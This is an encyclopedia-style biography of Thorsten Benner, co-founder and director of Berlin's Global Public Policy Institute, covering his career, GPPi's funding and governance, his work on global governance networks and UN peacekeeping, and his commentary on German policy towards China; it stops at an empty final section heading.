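# Thorsten Benner: co-founder and director of the Global Public Policy Institute

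## Education, early posts and the founding of GPPi

Thorsten Benner is a German political analyst. He co-founded the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, and is one of its three directors. His official GPPi biography, *Thorsten Benner*, lists his interests as German and European policy towards China, peace and security, the politics of data and technology, and the role of the United States, Europe and non-Western powers in making or unmaking global order. He writes for specialists and for newspapers and magazines, including *Foreign Affairs*, the *Financial Times* and *Die Zeit*.

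Much of his early work concerned global governance, meaning the rules, institutions and informal arrangements through which states and others handle problems that cross borders. No world government runs peacekeeping or climate policy, so states and others have to work out who does what, and much of GPPi's work is studying how well they do it.

"Think tank" is a looser term. *Think Tanks* (2021), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), traces it to American military slang of the Second World War for bug-proof rooms where officers could discuss their plans. Today's think tanks try to influence politicians' decisions by supplying them with knowledge. Bertram and Hoffmann (2020), in *Forschen und Beraten in der Außen- und Sicherheitspolitik*, a survey of German foreign policy institutes, used a tighter definition: a permanent,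 non-commercial and formally independent research body that sets its own agenda and wants to affect public debate and policy. They excluded consulting firms and institutes that mainly do commissioned research. Their list of 24 includes GPPi as a "policy institute", meaning a body that sees itself primarily as an adviser to politicians and officials. GPPi also sells consulting, so it falls rather close to the boundary of their definition.

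### Studies and first jobs

Benner studied political science, history and sociology at the University of Siegen in western Germany, the University of York in England and the University of California at Berkeley. He held scholarships from the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, the German Academic Exchange Service and the German National Academic Foundation. He then worked at the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a Berlin think tank, and at the UN Development Programme in New York. His published biographies give no dates for either post.

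Benner worked in Washington on the Global Public Policy Project, a small team that Wolfgang Reinicke, then in the World Bank's corporate strategy unit, put together in 1999. Jan Martin Witte was also on the team, which had about a year to find out whether networks of governments, companies and civil society groups could deal with global problems, and to advise the United Nations on the findings. The team's report to the UN Secretary-General, *Critical Choices*, came out in 2000. GPPi's *Our History* describes the institute as an outgrowth of the project.

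Benner studied for a master's degree in public administration at Harvard's Kennedy School from 2001 to 2003, and completed it. He was a McCloy Scholar, on a programme that sends six to eight young Germans to the school each year for a two-year course.

### Opening without money

Benner, Reinicke and Witte opened GPPi's Berlin office in October 2003, the year GPPi gives for its founding. Brookings' *Curriculum Vitae* (2017) for Reinicke dates his role as co-founder to 2001 and lists "incorporation" among his tasks, so planning may have begun well before the office opened.

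Reinicke was the senior partner. He had a doctorate in political science from Yale and had worked at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, from 1991 to 1998. The project and the institute both took their name from his 1998 book, *Global Public Policy*. He had also published *Tugging at the Sleeves of Politicians* (1996), a study of American think tanks and what Germany might learn from them, which the Bundestag's researchers were still citing 25 years later. From 2000 to 2011 he was also managing director of Galaxar, a Geneva firm that looks after one family's wealth.

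Witte had experience of the UN's dealings with business. ProCredit Holding's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) for him lists a few months at the UN Development Programme in 2000, followed by a post in the private-sector partnership unit of the UN Office for Project Services. He was still working towards a doctorate at Johns Hopkins when GPPi opened, and received it in 2005. Benner came from Harvard and had previously worked at DGAP and the UN.

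According to GPPi, the three had enjoyed the lively think tank culture of the United States and wanted to bring some of it to Germany and Europe. They also wanted to create a place for enterprising people who wished to combine research, advice and public argument. GPPi's *Panel discussion on think tanks in the US and Germany* (2005), a report on a debate that Benner moderated, gives an idea of what a German visitor admired about the American scene. Heinrich Kreft, a planner at the German Foreign Office who had worked at two Washington institutes, described a "revolving door" through which people move between think tanks, government and business. He also described a pool of experts who write opinion pieces and appear on CNN, in a market so competitive that almost every position has a defender.

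The conditions behind that culture were harder to reproduce in Germany. The Bundestag's researchers attributed American think tanks to weak parties, a legislature at odds with the executive, a highly developed media system and large-scale private patronage, which mattered most for a newcomer. Participants in the 2005 debate discussed where an independent German institute could find money while the state and business were cutting back and foundations were reluctant to put "risk capital" into new players. GPPi was then twenty months old, so the question had practical importance for the moderator.

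GPPi says it started with "an almost non-existent financial base", but it could sell the knowledge of partnerships between the UN and business gained in the Washington project. In January 2005 the UN Global Compact Office, which handles the UN's voluntary initiative for companies, commissioned an overview of such partnerships, which Witte and Reinicke wrote up as *Business UNusual*. This led to more work. The German development ministry paid for an international comparison of public-private partnerships, and the UN's internal oversight office paid for an evaluation of partnerships on climate change. UNICEF wanted help with cause-related marketing, in which a company links sales of a product to a charitable purpose.

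GPPi won its first multi-year, peer-reviewed academic grant for a study of UN peace operations that Benner directed. In 2009 GPPi and a partner, Groupe URD, won a tender to evaluate the "cluster approach", then a new system for coordinating humanitarian aid. Julia Steets led the team, which produced six country reports and a summary, and GPPi credits the evaluation with establishing its reputation among aid agencies. The same year Benner and three colleagues developed Global Governance Futures, a programme for young professionals who met to think ten years ahead about global problems. The Robert Bosch Foundation supported it, and it ran until 2020.

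In 2007 Witte started a series of workshops on the governance of energy markets, at first with money from the German Marshall Fund. He then left for KfW, Germany's state development bank (in 2008 by his CV, in 2009 by GPPi's biography of him). GPPi closed its energy programme at the end of 2013, after eleven workshops and two books. It attributes the closure to staffing rather than money, saying that the people who drove the programme had left and it could not find a full-time successor. Still, an institute with a core budget can keep a post open for a year or two, and GPPi had no such budget.

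### What project money does to independence

GPPi still has no endowment and is funded entirely by project grants, contracts and donations, according to its *Funding Structure & Sources*. The main funders are foundations, European governments, the European Commission and UN agencies. Part of the contract work is consulting. GPPi's *Consulting & Advisory Services* says the institute offers to analyze geopolitical risk, run workshops and conduct evaluations for companies and public bodies. As a non-profit, GPPi may not distribute the profits from this work, and it spends them on research and public debate.

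GPPi defends this model by arguing that having many funders is safer than having one. Under its rules, it refuses money from anyone who wants to control the direction or findings of its work, and from anti-democratic actors or those beholden to them. The rules also bar it from lobbying for particular laws or arranging meetings between donors and officials, and require it to publish a yearly financial overview naming all project funders.

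GPPi has a wide range of funders. Its 2022 list includes the Red Cross, the World Food Programme, the Canadian foreign ministry and Stiftung Mercator. The Robert Bosch Foundation is listed every year from 2014 to 2022, and the German Foreign Office every year from 2015. Benner comments on the Foreign Office's policy as part of his job.

Volker Perthes, who ran the much larger Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP) from 2005 to 2020, thinks project funding is the wrong way round. In IP Special (2025), an issue of DGAP's magazine about policy advice, he argued that institutes deliver independent results more reliably the less they have to find money for each project or get a funder's approval for it. Research institutes have jobs to protect, he pointed out, and the temptation to supply the result a client wants exists on both sides. Perthes was of course defending his own house, since SWP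 gets most of its money from the state. Bertram and Hoffmann saw a danger in dependence on public money too, but they also warned that think tanks may adjust to what they suppose their funders prefer, so that some subjects quietly drop out. (Their survey had sponsors of its own, the Bosch and Mercator foundations, both of which fund GPPi.)

Both arguments concern incentives across the field, and neither rests on an incident at GPPi. They do show a limit of its four rules, however. A rule can stop a funder from dictating an answer, but it does much less about the choice of question, because projects without funding mostly do not happen. Evaluation is also awkward because GPPi names the World Food Programme and the Red Cross among the organisations it has advised in this line of work and lists both as funders, though this disclosure at least lets readers see the overlap. Benner still criticises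 the government. In 2025 he attacked in print the previous cabinet's decision on the Chinese supplier Huawei, even though that cabinet's Foreign Office had been funding GPPi.

### Who runs the institute

Reinicke was director of GPPi for its first nine years and Benner was associate director, the title still used in an older biography of him at Peking University. On 1 November 2012, Benner and Steets became directors, and Reinicke, who by then was a dean in Budapest, became president (GPPi, 2012). Philipp Rotmann, now the third director, became associate director at the same time.

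Benner, Rotmann, Steets and the head of operations, Wade Hoxtell, share responsibility for hiring, staff development, fundraising, financial planning and communications. Most of them also lead work in one or more subject areas, a combination that is normal for a small institute. Reinicke's CV describes GPPi as "Germany's largest non-profit, independent think tank", with 20 international staff. That is hard to reconcile with Bertram and Hoffmann's survey, which puts GPPi in the bracket below 50 people and DGAP in the next one up.

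An unpaid executive committee oversees the managers and takes the decisions with larger financial or strategic consequences. GPPi's *Governance* lists seven members: Reinicke, the chair; the three directors; and three former managers, Witte, Andrea Binder and Claudia Meier. All seven are or were part of the management, which makes for continuity and probably trust, but provides no outside check. Some outside scrutiny has to come from German law, which requires GPPi, as a registered charitable association, to submit to regular audits of its governance and finances.

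### Teaching and boards

Benner has been involved with the Hertie School, a graduate school of public policy in Berlin, since its founding in 2003, and is a member of its adjunct faculty. From 2004 to 2007 he co-directed its executive course on global public policy, of which Reinicke was also a director. In early 2013 he taught a three-day seminar for practitioners, which the Hertie School announced as *Politics of reform in international institutions* (2013). The guests included a UN assistant secretary-general.

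Between 2011 and 2015, he also worked with the founders to help Central European University in Budapest build up its School of Public Policy. Reinicke was the school's founding dean. Both universities also funded GPPi in several years between 2015 and 2019.

GPPi's biography lists him on the global board of More in Common, a non-profit that works against political polarisation. More in Common's *Governance* does not list him as a board member, so his seat has probably lapsed. USCC's *Thorsten Benner*, an undated biography for a US congressional commission on China, also lists a board seat at the Make.org Foundation and an advisory role at Zahnräder Netzwerk, a platform for Muslim social entrepreneurs.

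### Advice as a profession

Benner contributed to "Beratung als Beruf" ("Advice as a Profession"), a set of nine short essays by policy advisers in the same issue of IP Special. His essay, "Erfüllende Sisyphos-Arbeit" ("Fulfilling Sisyphean Work"), used his ten years of work on China policy as an example. He wrote that he is not a China scholar and speaks no Mandarin. He learned from specialists who shared their knowledge, and his role was to develop proposals with them and campaign for these in public.

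Perthes defines the adviser's job more strictly. In his essay, he argues that good advice rests on research, preferably the adviser's own. He considers passing on other people's knowledge useful, but largely a task for assistants and desk officers inside ministries and parliament. By that standard, Benner's work on China is only partly scientific advice. It is closer to the work of the American type of expert Kreft described in 2005, who also argues in the newspapers.

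Benner judged the results to be mixed. German politicians had come to talk about China far more realistically, and he gave some of the credit to think tanks, along with members of parliament, ministry officials and the industry federation BDI. But policy had fallen further behind events, though not, in his view, for lack of knowledge. Experts had been discussing the risks of Huawei equipment in the 5G mobile network since 2018, yet the government let the company keep a large share of the network. He blamed lobbying, telephone companies' wish to save money, and politicians' fear that Beijing would retaliate against German firms.

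This explanation is convenient for an expert, and he offered it as a participant's judgement, without testing how much each factor mattered. But he also criticised his own side. He wrote that advocates of a tougher line had failed to reach influential people, and he singled out the trade unions, with whom they had had too little contact. The industrial unions, he added, had been late to understand the threat from Chinese competitors.

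Whether any of this counts as failure depends on how success is measured. Perthes holds that advice has succeeded once it is considered in the decision, even if the government then decides otherwise, since ministers must also weigh budgets, coalition partners and rival interests. Benner wants the policy to change. Bertram and Hoffmann doubted that anyone can prove such influence directly, so they measured demand instead, for example by counting invitations to parliamentary committees. The officials they interviewed described an indirect effect over long periods. Rachel Tausendfreund, who covers the United States for DGAP and wrote the essay before Benner's, said that good policy recommendations are very hard to give and that most people in the business fail at it at least half the time.

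## Research on global governance and the United Nations

Benner had an early chance at this kind of indirect influence in 2000, when Reinicke's team in Washington reported to the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan. The UN was preparing for a September summit of heads of state and government on its role in the new century. *Critical Choices* (Reinicke, Deng et al., 2000) urged the UN to promote global public policy networks, which are loose and often temporary arrangements in which governments, companies and civil society groups work together on one cross-border problem.

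The 164-page book draws on about twenty case studies that the project commissioned. Its lead authors were Reinicke and Francis Deng, a Sudanese diplomat and scholar. Benner was one of four other contributors, with Witte, Beth Whitaker and John Gershman, so an outsider cannot tell which ideas were his. When he, Reinicke and Witte presented the book in July 2000, Reinicke gave the diagnosis, Benner explained what networks do and Witte explained how to run them, according to a summary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2000). Benner was also a research fellow at DGAP at the time. By the following winter he was a policy analyst in the UN Development Programme's Office of Development Studies. The three kept writing about networks together and were franker about the weaknesses of networks in their later articles.

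### Why governments alone were not enough

Reinicke (1997) laid the groundwork for the project in *Global Public Policy*. He distinguished a state's legal sovereignty, which only another state can challenge, from its operational sovereignty, its practical ability to make policy work. He argued that globalisation leaves legal sovereignty intact but reduces operational sovereignty.

*Beyond Multilateralism*, Witte, Reinicke and Benner's spring 2000 summary of the project's results, describes how governments had been opening their markets for almost four decades, while many countries had become freer politically. Companies and campaigners took advantage of both changes. By 1998 about 60,000 transnational companies had sales of $9.5 trillion, more than total world trade, and the number of international NGOs had grown by over 60 per cent between 1981 and 1996. New technology then sped up these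 developments, but governments still had authority only within their own borders.

The result was called an "operational gap", meaning that governments lacked the information, knowledge and tools to respond. In *Global Public Policy*, a German version of the argument from the following winter, Reinicke, Benner and Witte traced the gap to geography, time and complexity. Many problems reach beyond any one government's territory. Financial markets and the media run around the clock, which leaves officials less time to decide. Trade decisions now affect the environment and security in ways that officials in one field cannot judge alone.

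They also described a "participatory gap", in which diplomats made decisions in closed meetings and the people, NGOs and companies affected had little say. They cited as a warning the Multilateral Agreement on Investment, a treaty that governments negotiated at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. At the Carnegie Endowment, the team attributed the treaty's failure to the deliberate exclusion of civil society. The article gave a more complicated and probably more accurate account, also blaming tone-deaf officials, a business sector that took little interest and overly radical NGOs.

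The diagnosis is more convincing than the inference from it to networks, because a gap in what governments can do does not show that networks can fill it. The German version lists protectionism, regional cooperation and closer coordination between governments as alternatives, but dismisses them in a single sentence as insufficient on their own. Benner, Reinicke and Witte (2004), in *Multisectoral Networks in Global Governance*, were more careful. Following the political scientist Robert Keohane, they wrote that a need for institutions does not create them, and that someone with the ability and incentive must build them.

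### What networks do

The case for networks rests on a division of labour. Civil society groups bring voluntary energy and legitimacy, companies bring money, and states and international organisations bring the power to make and enforce rules. Each also knows things the others do not. The authors wanted the ties to stay loose, because a network that builds its own bureaucracy loses its advantage over an ordinary organisation.

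In his part of the talk, Benner listed six functions of networks: putting subjects on the global agenda, negotiating standards, spreading knowledge, creating markets, carrying out decisions and building trust. The Medicines for Malaria Venture shows how creating a market was supposed to work. Drug companies had too little incentive to develop malaria treatments for people who could not pay much. Governments and foundations would therefore fund most of the research, while the companies contributed expertise and the venture owned any patents. The companies could sell the products to poor people at affordable prices, and royalties from the profitable ones would pay for more research.

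The category of "networks" is very wide, though. It includes the campaign to ban landmines, which a few governments and NGOs drove, and an international group for agricultural research that had been developing new crops since the 1970s. The authors admitted that they had no clear typology. Almost any success in international cooperation can count as evidence for networks defined this broadly, so claims about them are hard to test.

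### The World Commission on Dams

The team's favourite example was the World Commission on Dams. Protests had almost stopped the building of large dams, and nobody was happy with the result. Governments and the World Bank could not start new projects, construction companies were losing business, and NGOs had to spend heavily to keep blocking projects. In 1997 the World Bank and the World Conservation Union (IUCN) brought the sides together.

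The commission began work in May 1998 with twelve members, who ranged from a representative of the engineering company ABB to fierce opponents of dams. A forum of 50 people from NGOs, governments and companies reviewed its work. Foundations, companies and the public sector contributed money, so that no side could claim another had bought the result. The commission studied 125 dams and held consultations in the regions concerned. It published its standards for future dams in November 2000 and dissolved the following April.

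*Critical Choices* came out in May 2000, six months before those standards, so it could assess the process but not the result. That spring, Witte and colleagues were already writing that the commission had overcome the gridlock. Then the World Bank, which had helped to start the commission, said it would not treat the standards as binding on its own loans, and NGOs began to mobilise again.

In *Shaping Globalization*, Benner, Reinicke and Witte (2002) described this as a major setback and reported other problems. The commission had failed to consult the Indian government, which saw it as a tool of India's dam critics and tried to block its hearings there. The two-year mandate had kept the work on schedule, but it also meant that some key people had left by the time the standards needed promoting.

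They nevertheless reported the commission's work as a success, because bitter opponents had talked to each other and agreed on a text. Witte, Benner and Reinicke (2003), in *Global Public Policy Networks*, added that the World Bank's lending practice showed it could not ignore the standards, though they gave no examples of loans. This is a generous reading. The quarrel had been about which dams to build and how, and on that question a leading lender had kept a free hand. (Reinicke was on the World Bank's staff while he led the project, so the team was not observing the bank from any great distance.)

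### The advice to the UN and Annan's response

The team proposed that the UN work on three tracks. It should strengthen existing networks, above all in carrying out decisions and learning from experience. It should also use networks to help implement existing treaties, and help start new networks where an important problem had none. UN agencies could bring the parties together, offer them neutral ground, promote norms such as human rights, link local groups to global talks or provide money.

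Witte and colleagues did not want the UN to do all of this everywhere. They complained in 2000 that international organisations had joined networks without setting priorities or working out their proper role. To do better, the organisations would have to change their structures and cultures, and member states would have to take the lead. They insisted that networks complement governments rather than replace them.

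Annan's Millennium Report, *We the Peoples* (2000), includes a section on what he called "global policy networks", which takes up seven of the report's 369 paragraphs. Annan described these networks as loose coalitions of international institutions, civil society, companies and governments, and argued that states gain from joining because they can achieve together what they cannot alone. His list of the networks' functions is similar to Benner's. He also wrote that the UN's involvement had been "extensive but largely unplanned" and that the UN needed a more systematic approach.

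Reinicke and colleagues wrote that Annan had taken up central results of their project, and GPPi makes a similar claim. This is plausible, since the project was working for Annan and his complaint about unplanned involvement closely matches the team's. GPPi's short biography *Wolfgang Reinicke* also describes the project as a source of strategic guidance for the Millennium Report. But the report's section on networks does not mention the project. Annan had also told the World Economic Forum in 1999 that peace and prosperity depended on partnerships with business and civil society, so he did not need persuading on the general point. The team probably gave him a name for the idea, an account of what networks do and some examples.

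Annan ended the section by saying that the UN must determine how best to help networks succeed, without proposing an office, budget or deadline for doing so. Two years later, Benner and colleagues found that international organisations were still joining networks through the uncoordinated efforts of individuals frustrated with business as usual. The project seems to have changed the terms the UN used more than the way it was organised.

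### Objections to networks

Nobody can vote a network out of office or dismiss it as a minister can dismiss an official. In *Corporatism Goes Global*, Ottaway (2001) compared the new partnerships to corporatism, in which the state makes policy with recognised interest groups such as business and labour. She accepted that international organisations, business and civil society all had much to contribute, but she called global corporatism "a dangerous idea" and doubted that unrepresentative international bodies, unaccountable NGOs and large companies would make global governance more legitimate by working together. The political scientist Philip Cerny, whom Benner and colleagues also cited, feared that governance was taking private, oligarchic forms.

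Benner and his co-authors first replied in a 2002 chapter, arguing that corporatism builds interest groups into the formal structure of the state, whereas networks are usually temporary and have little bureaucracy. This is a better answer to the label "corporatism" than to Ottaway's objection, which concerned whom the participants represent, because a temporary body can still be unrepresentative. They also conceded in the chapter that networks can turn into closed shops.

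By 2004 Benner and his co-authors had a better answer to the question of how to hold networks accountable. In their "pluralistic system of accountability", several weaker checks would replace elections and orders from above. Organisations of the same type can hold each other to codes of conduct, donors can demand accounts, and customers can punish a company. The system would give courts only a minor role and rely most on reputation, since companies, governments and NGOs all fear public shaming. To make this possible, networks would have to publish how they choose their members, who funds them and how they make decisions. The system would also include independent evaluations, and national parliaments would debate the results.

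They also objected to the critics' standard of comparison. They argued that it is unfair to measure networks against a nonexistent ideal democracy when the real alternative is closed-door diplomacy between governments. That seems right, but reputation is a weaker check than they suggested. They admitted that it does not work on companies that don't care about their reputation, and expected such companies to stay out of networks anyway. The World Bank surely did care about its reputation, and it still declined to be bound by the dam standards.

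Benner and his co-authors called the balance between North and South the greatest challenge for networks. About 90 per cent of transnational companies had their headquarters in rich countries, and the large NGOs were mostly Western too, so a network that admits companies and NGOs may only increase the North's representation, as many people in developing countries feared. Members of parliament also felt bypassed, because ministries and agencies usually represented the government. Benner and his co-authors recommended inviting weaker groups at the start, helping participants from poor countries with money and training, and involving national parliaments. In 2002 they acknowledged that few networks had managed to respond to the North-South challenge.

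In 2000, Benner and his co-authors wrote that most of the networks were too young to evaluate fully. In 2004 they described the evidence as "largely impressionistic", noted that researchers tended to study successes, and called for comparisons with ordinary agreements between governments on the same problems. They also lacked conclusive evidence on whether networks could work in developing countries that lacked the basics of sound government. This assessment was candid, but it came four years after they had advised the UN to build more networks, and shortly before GPPi began earning money by advising UN agencies on partnerships.

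The dispute has continued under the term "multistakeholderism". TNI's *Multi-stakeholderism* (2016) criticises a World Economic Forum initiative for seeking to sideline decisions made between governments. Benner and his co-authors had not proposed this, but it is close to what Cerny feared. *Multistakeholderism* (2019), a review of global multistakeholder arrangements, still lists accountability and legitimacy among the issues they raise.

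### Learning in UN peace operations

Benner and his colleagues had praised networks as organisations that learn constantly from success and failure, and had described public institutions as painfully slow learners, but they had not really tested either claim. His next large project, which GPPi began in 2005, studied how the UN learns from its peace operations. Benner directed the study, and Philipp Rotmann, Andrea Binder and Stephan Mergenthaler were on the team.

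Organisational learning is a lasting change in an organisation's rules or practice that results from reflecting on its experience. If the head of a mission learns from a mistake and then leaves, the organisation has not necessarily learned anything. A new rule does not count as learning if governments impose it for reasons unrelated to the organisation's experience.

The study covered the decade after the Brahimi Report, a review of UN peacekeeping by a panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi. The UN published the report in August 2000, although GPPi's own history gives 2001. The team wanted to know what the UN had learned since then and what had helped or hindered that learning. They combined research on international relations with organisation theory and did fieldwork in Liberia, Timor-Leste and Haiti, which had all hosted UN missions.

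Learning in peace operations is hard to study and probably hard to achieve. GPPi describes the bureaucracy that runs them as fragmented and highly politicised. In his report, Annan complained that member states kept adding tasks without adding money and supervised the UN's programmes in excessive detail. Their disagreements often prevented the UN from acting at all, most obviously in peace operations. Under these conditions, an official could draw the right lesson from a failed mission and still be unable to change anything.

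Benner, Mergenthaler and Rotmann published the results with Oxford University Press in 2011 as *The New World of UN Peace Operations*. GPPi describes its own study as one of the first to open the "black box" of the peacekeeping bureaucracy and examine its internal politics in detail. The design was certainly stronger than that of *Critical Choices*. The researchers had years instead of months, and outside academics had reviewed the proposal before it received a grant. The researchers also looked for what blocked learning as well as what helped it, which gave them some protection against the bias towards success stories that Benner had criticised in 2004.

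### Global Governance Futures

Benner helped to set up the Global Governance Futures programme in 2009. Its fellows came from Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Africa and the United States, a better balance between North and South than many of the networks had achieved. The fellows analysed trends, built scenarios of how a global problem might develop over the next ten years, and recommended ways of dealing with it.

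According to GPPi, the method was meant to combine the fellows' knowledge and cultural perspectives with their convictions about what global governance should look like. Because the scenarios were not simply forecasts, whether they helped anyone prepare would be a fairer test than how many came true, though it is much harder to find out. GPPi found the tools useful enough to adopt similar ones in other projects.

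The programme's fellows who looked ahead to 2025 worked on internet governance, geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and arms control.

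## Commentary on German foreign policy and China

Benner's research mostly reached specialists, but he has written for a wider public for well over a decade. He has also published in the *Handelsblatt*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and the *International New York Times*, according to the biography held by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. His longer essays on German policy tend to appear in DGAP's magazine *Internationale Politik* and its English-language counterpart, IP Quarterly.

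### Interests instead of responsibility

In the spring of 2019 Benner attacked the use of "responsibility", a favourite word in German foreign policy. His article, published in English as *Enough Babble* in Berlin Policy Journal, starts with President Horst Köhler, who said in a 2010 radio interview that Germany might need military deployments to protect its trade. Critics accused Köhler of wanting economic wars, and he resigned. At the Munich Security Conference in 2014 a later president, Joachim Gauck, chose a safer term and called on Germany to take on more "responsibility". Ministers adopted the word at once, and Chancellor Angela Merkel later did too.

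Benner complained that the word "responsibility" lets politicians avoid hard choices, because nobody can be against it. He wrote that everyone knows Germany's interests (peace and security, prosperity, and democracy and human rights), so a debate is useful only when these conflict. In December 2018, for example, China imprisoned two Canadians after Canada arrested the daughter of Huawei's founder. Merkel avoided clearly taking Canada's side, although her foreign minister was courting Canada for an "alliance of multilateralists".

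He also complained that the government had passed off Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia, as a purely commercial matter. Yet he thought there were plenty of arguments that the pipeline served German interests, a judgement that looks poor after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Thomas Kleine-Brockhoff, who ran the German Marshall Fund's Berlin office, replied in the next issue of *Internationale Politik* with *Gegen Schwurbel-Politik* ("Against Waffle Politics") (Kleine-Brockhoff, 2019). He defended "responsibility" as shorthand for a real interest, arguing that Germany profits more than most countries from an open world order and should help to preserve it. He agreed with Benner about Canada and about the gap between German words and deeds, but he wanted to change the policy and keep the word. Their positions were fairly close, though Benner's has the advantage of forcing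 a government to say what it would give up.

Five years earlier, Benner and Reinicke had asked Germany to make such a choice over Hungary. Project Syndicate published their *Fixing Europe's Orbán Problem* in August 2014, after Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had announced that he wanted to build an "illiberal state". They listed an extra 40 per cent tax on advertising revenue, aimed at the last independent-minded television station, audits of civil society groups and a law giving government appointees a veto over university budgets. (Both men were then involved with a university in Budapest, so they knew the subject well and had a stake in it.)

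They argued that Germany should lead the response because it was Hungary's most important trading partner. They also argued that the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right alliance that included Merkel's party, should exclude Orbán's Fidesz, and that the EU should withhold funds and warn Hungary that it could lose its voting rights. The EPP did not suspend Fidesz until 2019, and Fidesz left the alliance in 2021.

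### Chinese influence in Europe

Orbán had named China's one-party state as one of his models, along with Russia and Turkey. Benner's interest in China grew out of this wider concern with authoritarian governments and their influence on democracies, which he wrote about in the *Financial Times* in 2016 and *Foreign Affairs* in 2017. China soon became his main subject. ChinaFile, an online magazine, lists six discussions he contributed to between August 2018 and June 2021, on subjects from Chinese influence at universities to EU summits.

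His largest work on the subject is *Authoritarian Advance* (Benner, Gaspers and colleagues, 2018), which GPPi published in February 2018 with MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China. Stiftung Mercator paid for part of the research. The report argued that China's political influence in Europe was growing fast and would matter more in the long run than Russia's. It said that China's leaders wanted above all to secure their rule at home, and also to present their system as superior to liberal democracy. It added that Russia spread disruption, whereas China wanted a stable EU with a large single market, as long as the EU was divided and compliant.

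The best evidence comes from EU decisions that need every member's consent. In July 2016, Hungary and Greece, both major recipients of Chinese money, fought to keep a direct reference to China out of an EU statement on the South China Sea. In March 2017, Hungary refused to sign a letter about the reported torture of Chinese lawyers. Three months later, Greece blocked an EU statement on human rights in China, and the EU failed for the first time to make a joint statement at the UN Human Rights Council.

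The report also covers the media and universities. At least seven European newspapers carried *ChinaWatch*, a paid supplement that came from a Chinese state newspaper and looked much like ordinary journalism. (Two of them, the *Handelsblatt* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, have also published Benner.) In Britain, the Chinese embassy contacted a student association at Durham University, which complained about a debate with a critic of Beijing, but the debate went ahead.

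Benner and his colleagues put much of the blame on Europeans. They described politicians who courted Chinese money and adjusted their policies before anyone asked them to, and called this "preemptive obedience". Shortly after the Chinese ambassador made a confidential visit to the Czech president's seat, the president and other leaders publicly rebuked three ministers who had met the Dalai Lama. Benner and his colleagues admitted that they could not tell whether China actively shaped such decisions or governments acted on their own to please it. They also found it hard to trace any effect of the supplements on newspapers' other coverage.

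Their map of influence across Europe is weaker evidence. MERICS searched English-language media from 2015 to 2017 and counted nine kinds of event, including meetings between heads of government and cultural events. The map therefore shows how much contact with China the English-language press reported, not how much influence China had. The authors also regarded all areas of interaction with China as potentially problematic, which makes it hard to count any contact as innocent.

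The report proposed that the EU screen foreign investments more strictly, ban party funding from outside Europe and require universities, think tanks and media to disclose Chinese money. It called on Germany and France to stop cultivating privileged relations with Beijing while complaining that smaller countries did the same. It also called for protecting Chinese people in Europe whom Beijing puts under pressure, and warned against a witch-hunt. Its proposal for more public and foundation money for independent research on China was sensible enough, but would also benefit institutes like the two that published the report.

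A later study, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reposted as *Borrowed mouths and laundered messages*, also finds that Chinese interference in Europe is growing. But it describes central and eastern Europe, the source of much of the alarm in the 2010s, as "something of a defensive vanguard" rather than a Trojan horse. The 2018 report seems to have been right about the trend but too pessimistic about the region.

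### The West's mistaken hopes

A month after the report, Benner explained in a Spiegel Online interview, *China Is the Most Difficult Strategic Challenge the West Has Faced* (2018), why Europe had been so unprepared. Most Western elites had believed that a richer China would become more democratic because its growing middle class would demand rights. They formed this view in the 1990s, just after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it seemed that a one-party state could not prosper. Germans expressed the hope in a rhyme, *Wandel durch Handel*, or "change through trade", as Constanze Stelzenmüller recalls in Brookings' *Can Europe survive China shock 2.0?* (2026). Benner's early work on networks also came out of that optimistic decade.

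Benner argued that China had shown advanced technology and economic success were possible under what he calls authoritarian state capitalism, in which a ruling party steers markets and companies towards its own political aims. The opening to China had lifted millions of Chinese people out of poverty and made Germany richer, so he did not consider it a complete mistake. He saw the error as assuming that China would inevitably become "more like us". He also warned against the opposite assumption, that Xi Jinping could govern stably for decades.

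Benner described the West's rivalry with China as a competition of systems, and thought it harder to manage than the Cold War. The Soviet Union was a military and ideological opponent with few economic ties to the West, whereas China competes with Western companies, supplies them and buys from them. The West also needs China's help on climate change and pandemics.

He and Thomas Wright of the Brookings Institution made a similar case to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In their testimony, *China's relations with U.S. allies and partners in Europe*, they said that Beijing wanted a stable but "pliant and fragmented" EU, a phrase taken almost word for word from *Authoritarian Advance*. Wright delivered the testimony in person.

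### Germany's China shock

By 2026 Benner was more worried about factories than about supplements and student clubs. In February 2026 he published *Germany's China Shock* in IP Quarterly with Jakob Hensing and Florian Klumpp. A German version was a cover story in Internationale Politik. The title alludes to the first "China shock", when cheap imports destroyed much American industry in the 2000s.

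Germany's trade deficit with China reached a record €87 billion in 2025, €20 billion more than the year before. The paper describes German industry as losing ground in three places. In China, German companies now make more of their goods locally and import less from home, but are still losing market share. In other countries, Chinese competitors are displacing them. In Germany, Chinese machinery and other goods cost up to 30 per cent less, helped by subsidies and a cheap currency. China's car exports rose from under one million in 2020 to seven million in 2025.

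Independent research supports most of this. Rhodium Group's *Germany's "China Shock" Revisited* puts German goods exports to China at €81.8 billion in 2025, the lowest in a decade and roughly half the value of German imports from China. German car exports to China fell by 66 per cent in three years, and the yuan has lost almost 20 per cent of its value against the euro since mid-2022. An OECD report, as summarised in the German Marshall Fund's *Decarbonizing Without Dependencies*, attributes 60 per cent of Chinese firms' gains in global market share since 2005 to subsidies, compared with 22 per cent for firms elsewhere. That is a large share, but much of the remainder could reflect Chinese firms' own competitiveness.

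The link to jobs is less certain. Benner and his co-authors write that Germany has lost well over 200,000 industrial jobs since 2019, and fear for hundreds of thousands more. But Wessling and Bartsch (2026) point out in *Germany*, a MERICS chapter on technology relations with China, that no reliable figures show how many of these losses China caused. According to Rhodium Group, only about 5 per cent of German exports went to China in 2025. The larger danger is therefore in third countries and in Europe, where most German exports go.

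### Rare earths and the question of blame

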